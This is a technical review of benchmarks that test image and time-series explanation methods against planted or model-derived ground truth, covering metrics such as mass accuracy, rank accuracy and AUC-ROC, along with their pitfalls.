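Grad-CAM did best on average. It takes the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, which are small grids showing where certain patterns occur, and weights each map by its average gradient. It then adds the maps, keeps the positive part and stretches the result to the size of the image. On mosaics of cats and dogs, its Focus averaged 0.94 for a trained network and 0.49 for the same network with random weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) came second. It passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Grad-CAM and LRP both scored 0.88, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.61 and SmoothGrad 0.58.

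The Focus score is based on the assumption that evidence for a class appears mainly in photographs of that class. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM's heatmap for "peacock" partly covered the round shield on an iguana's jowl, which looks like the eye spots on a peacock's feathers, and the score was 0.49. If the network does respond to the shield, the explanation is faithful but gets a lower score for it. Arias-Duart and colleagues use such cases to find biases in models, but we can't tell from a low score alone whether the explainer or the model is at fault.

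They also argue that mosaics stay within the training distribution, apart from the borders between photographs. Each photograph does resemble the training images, but the networks were not trained on four at once. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends the score to negative attributions, which should fall on the photographs of other classes. This makes it possible to calculate sensitivity as well as precision, but only for explainers that return negative attributions.

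BAM, a dataset by Yang and Kim, provides a known order of importance instead of a known region. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), it contains about 100,000 images, made by pasting objects from ten classes into photographs of ten kinds of scene. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) reports that a network trained to name the scene was more accurate without the pasted object, and that its confidence rose for 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly. The object therefore matters less to this network than the scenery it covers, so a good explainer should give the object a lower score.

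This key is weak because it only specifies which of two scores should be higher, but at least it comes from the behaviour of the trained model. Signs also matter, because an object that lowers the score for the correct scene should sometimes receive a large negative attribution, which a heatmap of absolute values would show as high importance.

### Questions about rendered scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses scenes in which the relevant object depends on a question. It builds on CLEVR, a visual question answering test with computer-rendered spheres, cubes and cylinders on a grey surface. Each of the paper's 10,000 images contains three to ten objects that differ in colour, material, size and shape. The network receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and picks one of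 28 answers. The software that draws the scene also produces the exact outline of every object.

For the 39,761 simple questions, the mask covers the one object the question asks about. Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparison or spatial relations and have no single correct mask. For a question about how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the narrowest mask contains only the cube, and wider ones add the objects that must be counted. The explainers ranked almost the same whichever mask Arras and colleagues used.

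They proposed two localisation metrics, which measure whether an attribution is in the right place:

mass accuracy = attribution inside the mask / attribution in the whole image

rank accuracy = share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside a mask of K pixels

An older metric, the pointing game, only checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Always pointing at the centre scores well on photographs because the object is usually there. The metrics can also give conflicting results, as in this example of a 20-pixel image with a four-pixel object.

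| Heatmap | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object pixel scores 10 and the other three score 0; all 16 background pixels score 1 | Hit | 10/26 = 0.38 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| All four object pixels score 2; one background pixel scores 3 and the rest score 0 | Miss | 8/11 = 0.73 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The network in the CLEVR-XAI experiments answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Some of the explainers had the following average results on those questions.

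| Explainer | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each explainer and ten ways of combining the scores for red, green and blue, then reported the best result on the same questions. Integrated Gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.27 when the baseline was a black image and 0.71 when it was the average colour of the training images.

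Part of that gain comes from the baseline rather than the network, because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The average colour is close to the grey of the background, so background pixels score almost zero regardless of the network. Returning each pixel's difference from grey, without using the network, would also score well on the mask of all objects, though it could not identify the target.

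Grad-CAM came first in the mosaics and last here, while Integrated Gradients went from near chance to second place in the table. Grad-CAM probably fell largely because the target regions are smaller here. Its coarse heatmap fits into a quarter of a mosaic but spills over the edges of a small sphere. On questions about large objects, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Integrated Gradients used a black baseline in the mosaics and a tuned one here. The tasks also differ, because, as Arras and colleagues point out, an image classifier detects the features of all its classes up to the last layer, so heatmaps for different classes tend to look alike, whereas a question changes the processing inside the network.

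It is uncertain whether the network uses only the target object. It could also infer the object's shape from its shadow, which the masks leave out. To test the masks, Arras and colleagues looked at questions about colour, because a shadow doesn't show an object's colour. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 on these questions, against 0.85 on all simple questions, and they concluded that the masks are valid. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because it relies on the heatmaps that the masks are meant to evaluate. A more direct test would be to change an object and see whether the network's answer changes.

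### Birds with removable parts

Localisation metrics also don't measure how the scores are distributed inside the mask. Suppose an object has two pixels whose correct scores are 5 and −3. If every pixel outside the mask scores zero and the metric uses absolute values, then (5, −3), (−3, 5) and (0, 8) all get a perfect mass accuracy of 1, although only the first is correct.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) made it possible to check the relative importance of different regions. Its rendered cartoon birds have a neutral body and five removable parts: beak (4 versions), eyes (3), feet (4), tail (9) and wings (6). These allow 2,592 combinations, of which 50 were picked at random as the classes. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

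The software measures the beak's importance by rendering the same scene without it and recording how much the network's score for the class drops. A network trained only on complete birds might respond oddly to one with no beak, so Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five random parts from the birds in half of the training images. The correct output for an incomplete bird is an equal probability for every class that has all the remaining parts. A beakless bird is then a normal input, and any change in the output comes from the missing beak rather than from the image being unfamiliar. The drawback is that the benchmark can only test networks trained in this way. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues later extended the design to other data types.

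An explainer's score for a part is the sum of the scores it gives to the pixels in that part. Hesse and colleagues grade three properties, each from 0 to 1.

- Completeness measures whether the parts that the explainer marks as important are enough to keep the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the explainer leaves out parts and background objects that don't matter.
- Correctness is ½ + ½ × the average rank correlation between the explainer's scores for the five parts and the measured drops. A score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation.
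- Contrastivity uses two other classes that each share two different parts with the bird. The explanation for each class should favour that class's own two parts, and guessing gives about 0.5.

They tested 24 combinations of network and explainer. The table gives completeness / correctness / contrastivity for four explainers on two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The RISE method hides random areas of the image and averages the effects.

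| Explainer | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 / 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.59 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.65 / 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 / 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.70 / 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.79 / 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Gradient × input | 0.84 / 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.67 |

BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, had the highest average over the three properties, at 0.90. Integrated Gradients was the best of the explainers that work on all three networks. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher on VGG16 (0.86 against 0.85), but retraining a network changed such averages by up to 0.039, so this difference means little. LIME's overall scores of about 0.3 are misleading because Hesse and colleagues used a version that only marks pixels as important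 or not. This leaves correctness and contrastivity undefined, and the average counts both as zero.

Correctness was the weakest property. Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 had a contrastivity of 0.98, but its correctness of 0.59 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. A localisation metric would not have revealed this. Hesse and colleagues suggest that explainers may convey relative importance poorly, or that one score per region may summarise the network too simply.

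The design of the birds may also contribute. Only 50 of 2,592 combinations are used, so any four parts usually identify the class. The remaining four parts match another class only about 4% of the time when the eyes are removed and 14% when the tail is. A network that had learned its training task perfectly would usually be just as confident after losing any one part, much as an OR of two 1s stays at 1 when one of them becomes 0. Correctness would then depend on changes in the network's raw score that don't affect its answer. It is still a fair test of whether an explainer predicts the effect of removing one part, but other definitions of importance, such as Shapley values, could rank the parts differently.

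### Planted shapes and edge filters

In Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, the images are abstract: 64 × 64 pixels in grey, with one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. The usual recipe is

image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background,

where α sets how clearly the shape stands out. There are four classification tasks.

- Linear: a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, each added to the background.
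- Multiplicative: the same shapes in the same places, but multiplied with the background.
- Translations and rotations: a T or an L anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- XOR: both shapes in every image, each either added or subtracted. In one class the two have the same sign, and in the other they have opposite signs.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and greyscale photographs from ImageNet. The mask covers the tetromino, or both positions where its presence or absence is informative. Clark and colleagues tested sixteen explainers on up to three kinds of network per task, using 40,000 images for each dataset.

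They also included four null baselines that don't use the network: random numbers, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors. One of their metrics, mass accuracy, doesn't penalise a heatmap for covering only part of the shape. Another, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the heatmap's scores would have to move to match the mask, so it penalises scores just outside the mask less than scores far from it.

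No explainer was best in every case. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the explainers in the XOR task and the task with moving shapes. The filter responds to abrupt changes in brightness, and a smoothed background has few of these apart from the outline of the tetromino. Clark and colleagues had to make the moving shapes very prominent before the networks could learn the task (α was 0.375 on smoothed backgrounds, compared with 0.02 in the linear task), so they advise caution about these results.

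The filter's success shows that a high localisation score can come from the image alone, though it doesn't prove that the explainers are unfaithful. A benchmark with conspicuous shapes therefore needs a control like this filter before its scores can count as evidence about the model.

### The suppressor dispute

Most explainers did worse on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, which are features that have no relation to the label by themselves but help a model remove noise from other features. Researchers disagree about whether an explainer should mark these features as important.

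Take one pixel on an object and one on the background. The object is a little brighter or darker than usual (signal = 1 or −1), and this determines the label. The lighting, which is noise here, varies more, with a standard deviation of 3, and affects both pixels equally. So

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise, and f = x₁ − x₂ = signal.

We could predict the label correctly 63% of the time from x₁ alone, but could only guess from x₂ alone. We are always right when we use both, so the model must use x₂ to get every label right.

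If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, then x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, single-feature removal, gradient × input, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the scores (4, −3). Under the XAI-TRIS key, only x₁ is correct, because x₂ is unrelated to the label. The 3 units on x₂ are a false positive, and the mass accuracy is 4/7 = 0.57. With noise of 30, the scores are (31, −30) and the mass accuracy is 0.51. Under a model-level key, both explanations are fully correct.

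Clark and colleagues argue that people expect highlighted features to be related to the label. On a brain scan, a doctor who saw a score of −3 on healthy tissue could conclude that this tissue is a sign of the disease, or distrust a model that works perfectly. The score can also grow without limit while the signal stays the same. They prefer explanations that pass a statistical test. Some methods do, such as the covariance of each feature with the model's output, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a platform for such benchmarks, accepts that suppressors can be useful to a model but still treats highlighting them as a source of misinterpretation.

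The case for giving x₂ credit is that the model's output depends on it. If x₂ rises from 3 to 5 while x₁ stays at 4, the output falls from 1 to −1 and the prediction flips. A change in lighting would alter both pixels, but a faulty sensor or someone tampering with the image might alter only one. An explanation that scores x₂ at zero would hide this weakness from an auditor.

The XOR task also makes the statistical criterion look less clear-cut. A pixel in the T is equally often brighter and darker in both classes, so by itself it is uninformative about the label, just like x₂. It becomes informative only in combination with the L. Clark and colleagues count it as important because their definition also includes features that are tied to the label by construction. It differs from a suppressor because the designer used the T to define the label, so the distinction depends on the data rather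 than the model.

Both answer keys are defensible. As with correlated columns in a table, the choice depends on whether someone wants to learn about the disease or the model. XAI-TRIS results on smoothed backgrounds shouldn't be read as measurements of faithfulness, because a perfectly faithful explainer would score below full marks there.

### Part real, part synthetic

Benchmarks can also add artificial evidence to real images. *EXACT* describes a dataset made from brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults. Software adds three to five white spots to each slice, and the network has to classify them as round or irregular. The spots resemble white matter hyperintensities, which doctors associate with ageing and dementia.

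The designer knows the position of every spot to the pixel, and the surrounding anatomy is real. However, the adults were all between 22 and 37 years old, so they vary less than hospital patients would. Both classes use healthy scans as the background, so a model cannot infer the label from differences between patients and healthy people, such as age or type of scanner.

But the designer controls only the planted part. Brain tissue next to a planted spot can act as a suppressor by helping the network separate the spot from what lies beneath it, and nobody knows how much a given network uses that tissue. Pasting can also leave artificial edges or brightness levels that real lesions lack, and an explainer that finds these may not find a real tumour. The objects in mosaics are real, so the answer key doesn't show where in a photograph the evidence lies.

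Realistic backgrounds may also add less than expected. Hesse and colleagues tried putting real photographs behind their birds and adding textures to the birds' parts. The networks learned to ignore both, the results hardly changed, and the final dataset uses the simpler images.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Even on carefully designed images, a trained network can solve the task in an unintended way. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

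Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand, as Lee and colleagues did for tables in XAI-Units. Their main network decides which of several colours covers the most pixels. It is built from units that compute ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For whole numbers, the expression

ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the version for i = N from the version for i = N − 1 gives a detector that responds only to the number N. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values, recognise an exact colour: the network adds their outputs, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, so the result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels.

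Every coloured pixel then matters equally. The answer key also gives each pixel's sign, which is positive for pixels of the target colour, since they raise that colour's probability, and negative for pixels of the competing colours, which lower it. An explainer passes if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is at least 0.5.

DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of its scores. It failed when they compared positive and negative scores separately, because it gave both signs to pixels of the same colour. Mass accuracy on absolute values would not have revealed this error. LIME passed or failed depending on the software that divided the image into superpixels. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the exact background colour, a very dark grey. As in the CLEVR scenes, that baseline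 guarantees a score of zero for every background pixel, which no single colour would do in a photograph.

Zhang and colleagues say that failing this test shows an explainer is unfaithful for at least one network of this type, while a pass applies only to the network tested. A failure still needs interpretation because the network is unusual. Each number detector stays at zero until the value is within one unit of its target, so the gradient is zero along most of the path that Integrated Gradients follows. Trained networks rarely respond so abruptly. The tests cover only convolutional and fully connected networks, not transformers.

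## Time series with a known answer

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a patient's pulse every minute. Many series record several quantities at once, called channels. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, typically has twelve. The channels and time steps form a grid, so a designer can plant a pattern in one region and use that region as the answer key, as in an image.

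The answer key is harder to get right for time series than for images. Neighbouring values usually depend on each other. If a pulse was 80 at 10:00 and 82 at 10:02, the value at 10:01 adds little, and a model can do without it. The pattern that matters may be a shape, such as a sudden dip, but it may also be a frequency or the time between two events, which don't belong to any single time step. An explanation can also find the right moment but the wrong channel. A nurse who knows only that something at 3 a.m. triggered a warning can't tell whether it was the pulse or the blood pressure.

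Benchmarks need planted answers more for time series than for images, because few people could look at a sensor trace and say which stretch should matter. In a photograph, anyone can see whether a heatmap covers the wolf. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025) describes time series as particularly non-intuitive for humans.

### Boxes in a grid of channels and time steps

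In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 synthetic datasets, most with 50 channels and 50 time steps. They filled each series with one of seven kinds of background, from independent noise to values that depend on earlier ones. In most datasets, they then added 1 to every value in a chosen region if the series belonged to the positive class and subtracted 1 if it belonged to the negative class.

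The regions had ten layouts. In some, the region was a box that covered either more than 35% of the cells or less than 10%, and it was either fixed in the middle or its position varied between series. In others, the region covered most channels for a few time steps, or a few channels for most time steps. In two layouts, the position of the region determined the class.

Ismail and colleagues trained two kinds of LSTM, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. LSTMs are recurrent networks, which read a series step by step and keep a memory. The convolutional network slides filters along the time axis, and the transformer compares time steps with each other. They tested ten explainers and a random control, and reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%. Their weighted precision is mass accuracy calculated over the cells above a cut-off. They also calculated precision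 and recall separately for time and channels, counting a time step as informative if any of its channels was informative.

Most combinations of network and explainer did badly, and many were close to random. The explainers usually found the right time steps but not the right channels; when one cell scored high, almost all the other channels at that step did too. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of explainer. When Ismail and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring cells with fresh background values, accuracy usually fell most steeply for the explainers with the lowest precision and recall.

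Ismail and colleagues then treated the grid as an image and gave it to an ordinary convolutional network, whose gradients did pick out the box. Handwritten digits gave a similar result. The maps were readable when the 784 pixels formed one channel of 784 steps, but harder to read when they formed two channels of 392 steps. They concluded that explanation methods fail to distinguish the importance of time from the importance of channels when the input has both, but did not establish the mathematical reason.

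*On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) divides explainers for time series into those that score time and features jointly and those that handle them one after the other. The remedy that Ismail and colleagues proposed, temporal saliency rescaling, belongs to the latter group. It works on top of any explainer:

1. Set all channels at one time step to zero, run the explainer again and add up how much all the scores change. The total is the relevance of that time step.
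2. For time steps above a threshold, do the same with one channel at a time to get the relevance of each channel.
3. Multiply the two numbers to get the score of each cell.

For the temporal convolutional network, rescaling raised the gradient's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on the middle box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on the moving box. These improvements are modest and take a lot of computation, since the full version of rescaling can require about 2,550 runs of the explainer on a 50 × 50 grid.

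A faster version needs only 100 runs because it gives each channel one relevance for the whole series, but this can produce false positives. Suppose temperature matters only in the first hour and pressure only in the second, and both hours and both channels have a relevance of 1. Multiplying each hour's relevance by each channel's then gives 1 in every cell, including pressure in the first hour. This error cannot occur when the informative region is a rectangle, as most of the planted regions were, so the benchmark would rarely reveal it.

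### What a 95% accurate network has to use

More fundamentally, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* that the answer key is correct only if the network uses all of the planted information and nothing else.

A rough calculation shows how far a network could depart from this. If the box covers 875 cells, 35% of the grid, and every cell in the grid has independent noise with standard deviation 1, the average of any three cells in the box has the right sign 96% of the time. A network could therefore pass the 95% threshold using three cells and ignoring the other 872. It could also add up all 2,500 cells in the grid. The box would contribute 875 or −875 to the sum, while the noise would have a standard deviation of only 50, so the network would practically never be wrong. The gradient of this sum is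 the same in every cell, so a faithful gradient map would not show the box.

Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need every informative cell. But it is unclear how much of the confusion between time and channels comes from the explainers, and how much from networks that respond to every channel at a given moment. The comparison with the image network doesn't resolve this, because that network may have learned to use different cells.

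### Adding two frequencies

Turbé and colleagues also objected that a constant shift lets a network classify a series by its average, without learning the order of the values. Their dataset is meant to prevent this. Each series has six channels and 500 time steps, and every channel contains a slow sine wave as background. Two randomly chosen channels also each get a 100-step burst of a faster sine wave at a random position. The burst frequencies, f₁ and f₂, are whole numbers from 10 to 50. The label is 1 if f₁ + f₂ is at least 60 and 0 otherwise. Each of the other four channels has a 50% chance of containing a square wave, which doesn't affect the label.

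A network that measured only one burst could be right at most 75% of the time. For example, if one frequency is 50, the sum always reaches 60, but if it is 30, the two labels are almost equally likely. High accuracy therefore shows that a network uses both channels, which the planted boxes could not guarantee. It doesn't show that the network uses all 100 steps of each burst, since a few cycles may be enough to measure the frequency.

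For this reason, Turbé and colleagues scored explanations with a removal test rather than against the bursts. They replaced time steps with noise in order of their scores and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. They had also corrupted random parts of the training series so that the altered inputs would resemble data the network was trained on. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. GradientSHAP averages gradients at points between the input and a set of baselines.

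| Explainer | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random scores | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first on all three networks. It also came first on two real datasets, one of engine signals and one of ECGs, except on the convolutional network for ECGs, where DeepSHAP did better. KernelSHAP was about as good as random scores. With 3,000 inputs per series, it probably drew far too few feature sets, as it seems to have done in XAI-Units. Turbé and colleagues also found that the scores were better at ranking steps than at measuring how much each one contributed. A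 step with a score of 0.1 usually mattered more than one with 0.05, but it didn't necessarily account for 10% of the prediction.

Averages like these can hide failures on individual series. In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) used a four-channel version of the dataset and a transformer with 92% accuracy. When they replaced the 15% of steps that DeepSHAP scored highest, the network's score fell by 66% on average. The score fell sharply in some series, where these steps clustered in the planted burst, but hardly changed in others, where they were scattered over the whole series. Wei and colleagues note that a prediction close to the boundary between classes is easier to change, so part of the variation may come from the network rather than the explainer.

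### xaitimesynth

Researchers who wanted time series with a planted answer used to write their own generator for each study. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, introduced a Python package that does this work. Every series is the sum of two parts,

x = background + pattern,

where the pattern is zero outside a window. The background can be noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle, for example, and the pattern a peak, a trough or a pulse. The package stores the window as a mask. In a series with several channels, each channel can have its own background and pattern, and the user can choose whether the windows line up.

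Baer's example has two classes of 100-step series with noise of standard deviation 1. One class contains a bell-shaped pulse and the other an oscillation. Both patterns have an amplitude of 3 and occupy a 30-step window at a random position. The user trains a model, runs an explainer and passes the scores back to the package, which offers eight metrics.

The following ten-step series has a pattern in steps 4 to 6. The last two rows are possible attributions, one broad and one with a single spike.

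| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Series | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad attribution | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
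| Spike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The broad attribution has 10 of its 15 points inside the window, so its mass accuracy is 10/15 = 0.67. AUC-ROC, another of the package's metrics, is the chance that a random step inside the window scores higher than a random step outside it, with ties counting half. The three steps inside and seven outside form 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. Steps 4 and 5 score higher than all seven outside steps, and step 6 scores higher than five of them, so the AUC-ROC is 19/21 = 0.90.

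The spike has a perfect mass accuracy of 1. But steps 5 and 6 only tie with the steps outside, so its AUC-ROC is (7 + 3.5 + 3.5)/21 = 0.67. The two metrics therefore rank the attributions in opposite orders. A null explainer that gives every step the same score gets a mass accuracy of 0.30 and an AUC-ROC of 0.50.

The spike would be the better explanation of a network that responds only to a sudden rise, and something like this may happen in practice. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) added a constant upward shift to 150-step series, lasting 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. Two networks classified every test series correctly, but for the class with the longer shift, the explanations overlapped with the shifted window about as well as random scores would. Baer and colleagues think the explainers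 marked the points where the level changed instead of the whole window, and accept that a model may legitimately rely on such points.

They measured the overlap with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Random scores get a higher AUC-PR when the window is longer, so they rescaled it to

(AUC-PR − p) / (1 − p),

where p is the share of steps inside the window. Random scores then get about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1, whatever the window's length. The package offers this correction too.

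### Leaks outside the window

Low overlap can also mean that the network used a shortcut, an unintended clue to the label. Baer and colleagues placed the window at random, which prevents a network from using the window's position as a clue. But a pattern can also change the statistics of the whole series, and a network could use those instead.

In another of their datasets, both classes contain a 60-step sine wave, with an amplitude of 1 in one class and 2 in the other. The noise has a variance of 1. If we square all 150 values and add them up, the noise contributes 150 on average, and the wave contributes 30 in one class and 120 in the other. The totals average 180 and 270, and a threshold between them gives the right class about 97% of the time.

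A network that used this total would respond to every step, including those that contain only noise. For a series with the larger wave, the steps inside the window contribute on average 180 of the total of 270. A perfectly faithful attribution would therefore have a mass accuracy of only 0.67.

Normalising the data can remove one leak but create another. Baer and colleagues standardised each series to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the totals no longer differ. But standardising shrinks a series with a larger wave more, so the noise outside the window now has a standard deviation of 0.91 in one class and 0.75 in the other. A classifier that used only those 90 steps could be right more than 90% of the time. The correct explanation of that classifier would lie entirely outside the mask, so its mass accuracy would be zero. The same can happen in xaitimesynth if the user standardises each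 series separately.

Both networks were at least 99.7% accurate on this dataset, so they probably used the wave as well, but we can't tell from the accuracy how much they relied on the noise. Baer warns about shortcuts from such differences in signal statistics. A designer can look for them in two ways before running any explainer.

- Train a simple classifier on the mean and variance of each series. If it does better than chance, these statistics reveal the label. This check would find the leak in the original sine data but not in the standardised data, where every series has the same mean and variance.
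- Hide the window and train a classifier on the remaining steps. It should do no better than chance. The hidden stretch must have the same length and filler in both classes, or it will give the label away.

The best fix is to choose patterns that change the mean and variance by the same amounts in each class. For example, the classes could have waves of the same amplitude with periods of 10 and 20 steps. Both waves would add 120 to the sum of squares, so standardising would shrink the noise by the same factor on average.

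Even clean data do not show what a particular network has learned. synmod, another Python package, avoids this problem by generating the model together with the data. One formula computes the labels from the relevant channels, and the model to be explained adds a weighted contribution from irrelevant channels to that formula. An explainer is therefore correct to report the irrelevant channels, although a mask based on the labels would count them as errors. As with other hand-built models, results may not apply to trained ones.

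### Rhythms and missing events

A time window works poorly as the correct answer when the evidence has no definite place in time. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) gives the example of estimating heart rate from an optical pulse sensor. Every time point in the signal contains both the heartbeat and interference, so a high score at one moment doesn't show which of the two the model used. If a benchmark planted such a rhythm throughout a series, the mask would cover every step, and even random scores would have a mass accuracy of 1.

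One solution is to convert the series into its component frequencies and mark the relevant frequency instead. This works for a steady rhythm but not for a brief shape. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) plants both kinds of pattern and notes that a brief shape spreads over many frequencies, each with a very small amplitude. A series that contains both needs two answer keys, one marking the frequency of the rhythm and one marking when the shape occurs.

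The correct explanation is even harder to define when a class is distinguished by the absence of a pattern. In an example from *Data Structure*, a page of xaitimesynth's documentation, one class contains a pulse and the package stores a mask only for that class. A model identifies the other class by the lack of a pulse anywhere in the series, so no time step matters more than the others.

Integrated Gradients would reveal little here. An all-zero baseline also has no pulse, so the model's output is about the same for the baseline and the input, and the scores sum to nearly zero. A baseline with a pulse would produce larger scores, but mostly at the arbitrary position where the designer put the pulse. A missing heartbeat is easier to mark because the rhythm of the other beats indicates when it should have occurred. Gradient × input would still give the gap a score of zero if the signal is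 zero there.

In the forecasting benchmark from *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026), a model takes 96 past steps of four channels and predicts the next 24. Every channel has a 24-step cycle that continues into the future, and the answer mask leaves this cycle out. That is reasonable if the model gets its position in the cycle from another source, such as a clock. But if the model has to infer the position from the past values, a faithful explanation will lose points for showing that the model uses them.

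## One intervention procedure applied to images, time series and tables

A planted window marks where the evidence lies in the data, but a trained network may use only some of it, or something else entirely. In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published a framework that takes the answer key from the model's behaviour instead. They change one part of an input, run the model again and use the difference as the part's correct score:

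gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j).

If removing a bird's wings lowers the probability of its class from 0.9 to 0.6, the wings score 0.3. This score is ground truth about the model, so it remains valid even when the model has learned the wrong features. The idea comes from FunnyBirds, where software can render a bird without its beak. The new framework extends the idea to black-and-white images, time series and tabular data.

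### Silhouettes, outlines and table rows

For the images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned each cartoon bird into a white silhouette on a black background. Some of the 50 classes had differed only in colour and now looked identical, so they dropped the duplicates and kept 47. To remove a part, they set its pixels to 0. All pixels in a part share the same correct score.

The time series come from the same silhouettes. Software traces the bird's outline and records each point's distance from the bird's centre, which gives a series of up to 1,251 steps. A beak or tail shows up as a bump. A part is removed by deleting it from the image and tracing the outline again, still measuring from the original centre.

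The table has no connection with birds. It has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/100, and its label comes from a formula by Cortez and Embrechts. The label is 1 if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6,

and 0 otherwise. Here the change is much smaller: instead of removing a feature, they lower it by one level, for example from 0.50 to 0.49. This needs no baseline, and they say that the altered row always stays within the valid range. (That isn't quite true, because a feature at 0 has no lower level. About 3% of the possible rows contain one.)

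| | Silhouettes | Outline series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an input | 65,536 pixels | Up to 1,251 steps | 3 features |
| Model | ResNet-50 trained on photographs, with new final layers | MultiRocket, which applies random filters, with a linear classifier | Small neural network |
| F1 score | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Change behind the answer key | Delete one part of the bird | Delete one part and retrace the outline | Lower one feature by 1/100 |

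Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the low F1 score on time series doesn't matter, because the key describes what the model does, whether or not its prediction is right. This is correct in principle, but an uncertain model's output may barely change when part of the input disappears. Because the metrics compare relative sizes, they can turn these tiny changes into large differences in importance.

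### Nine explainers and three metrics

The main metric, SIM, scales the explainer's scores and the answer key so that each sums to 1, then adds up the overlap:

SIM = Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ).

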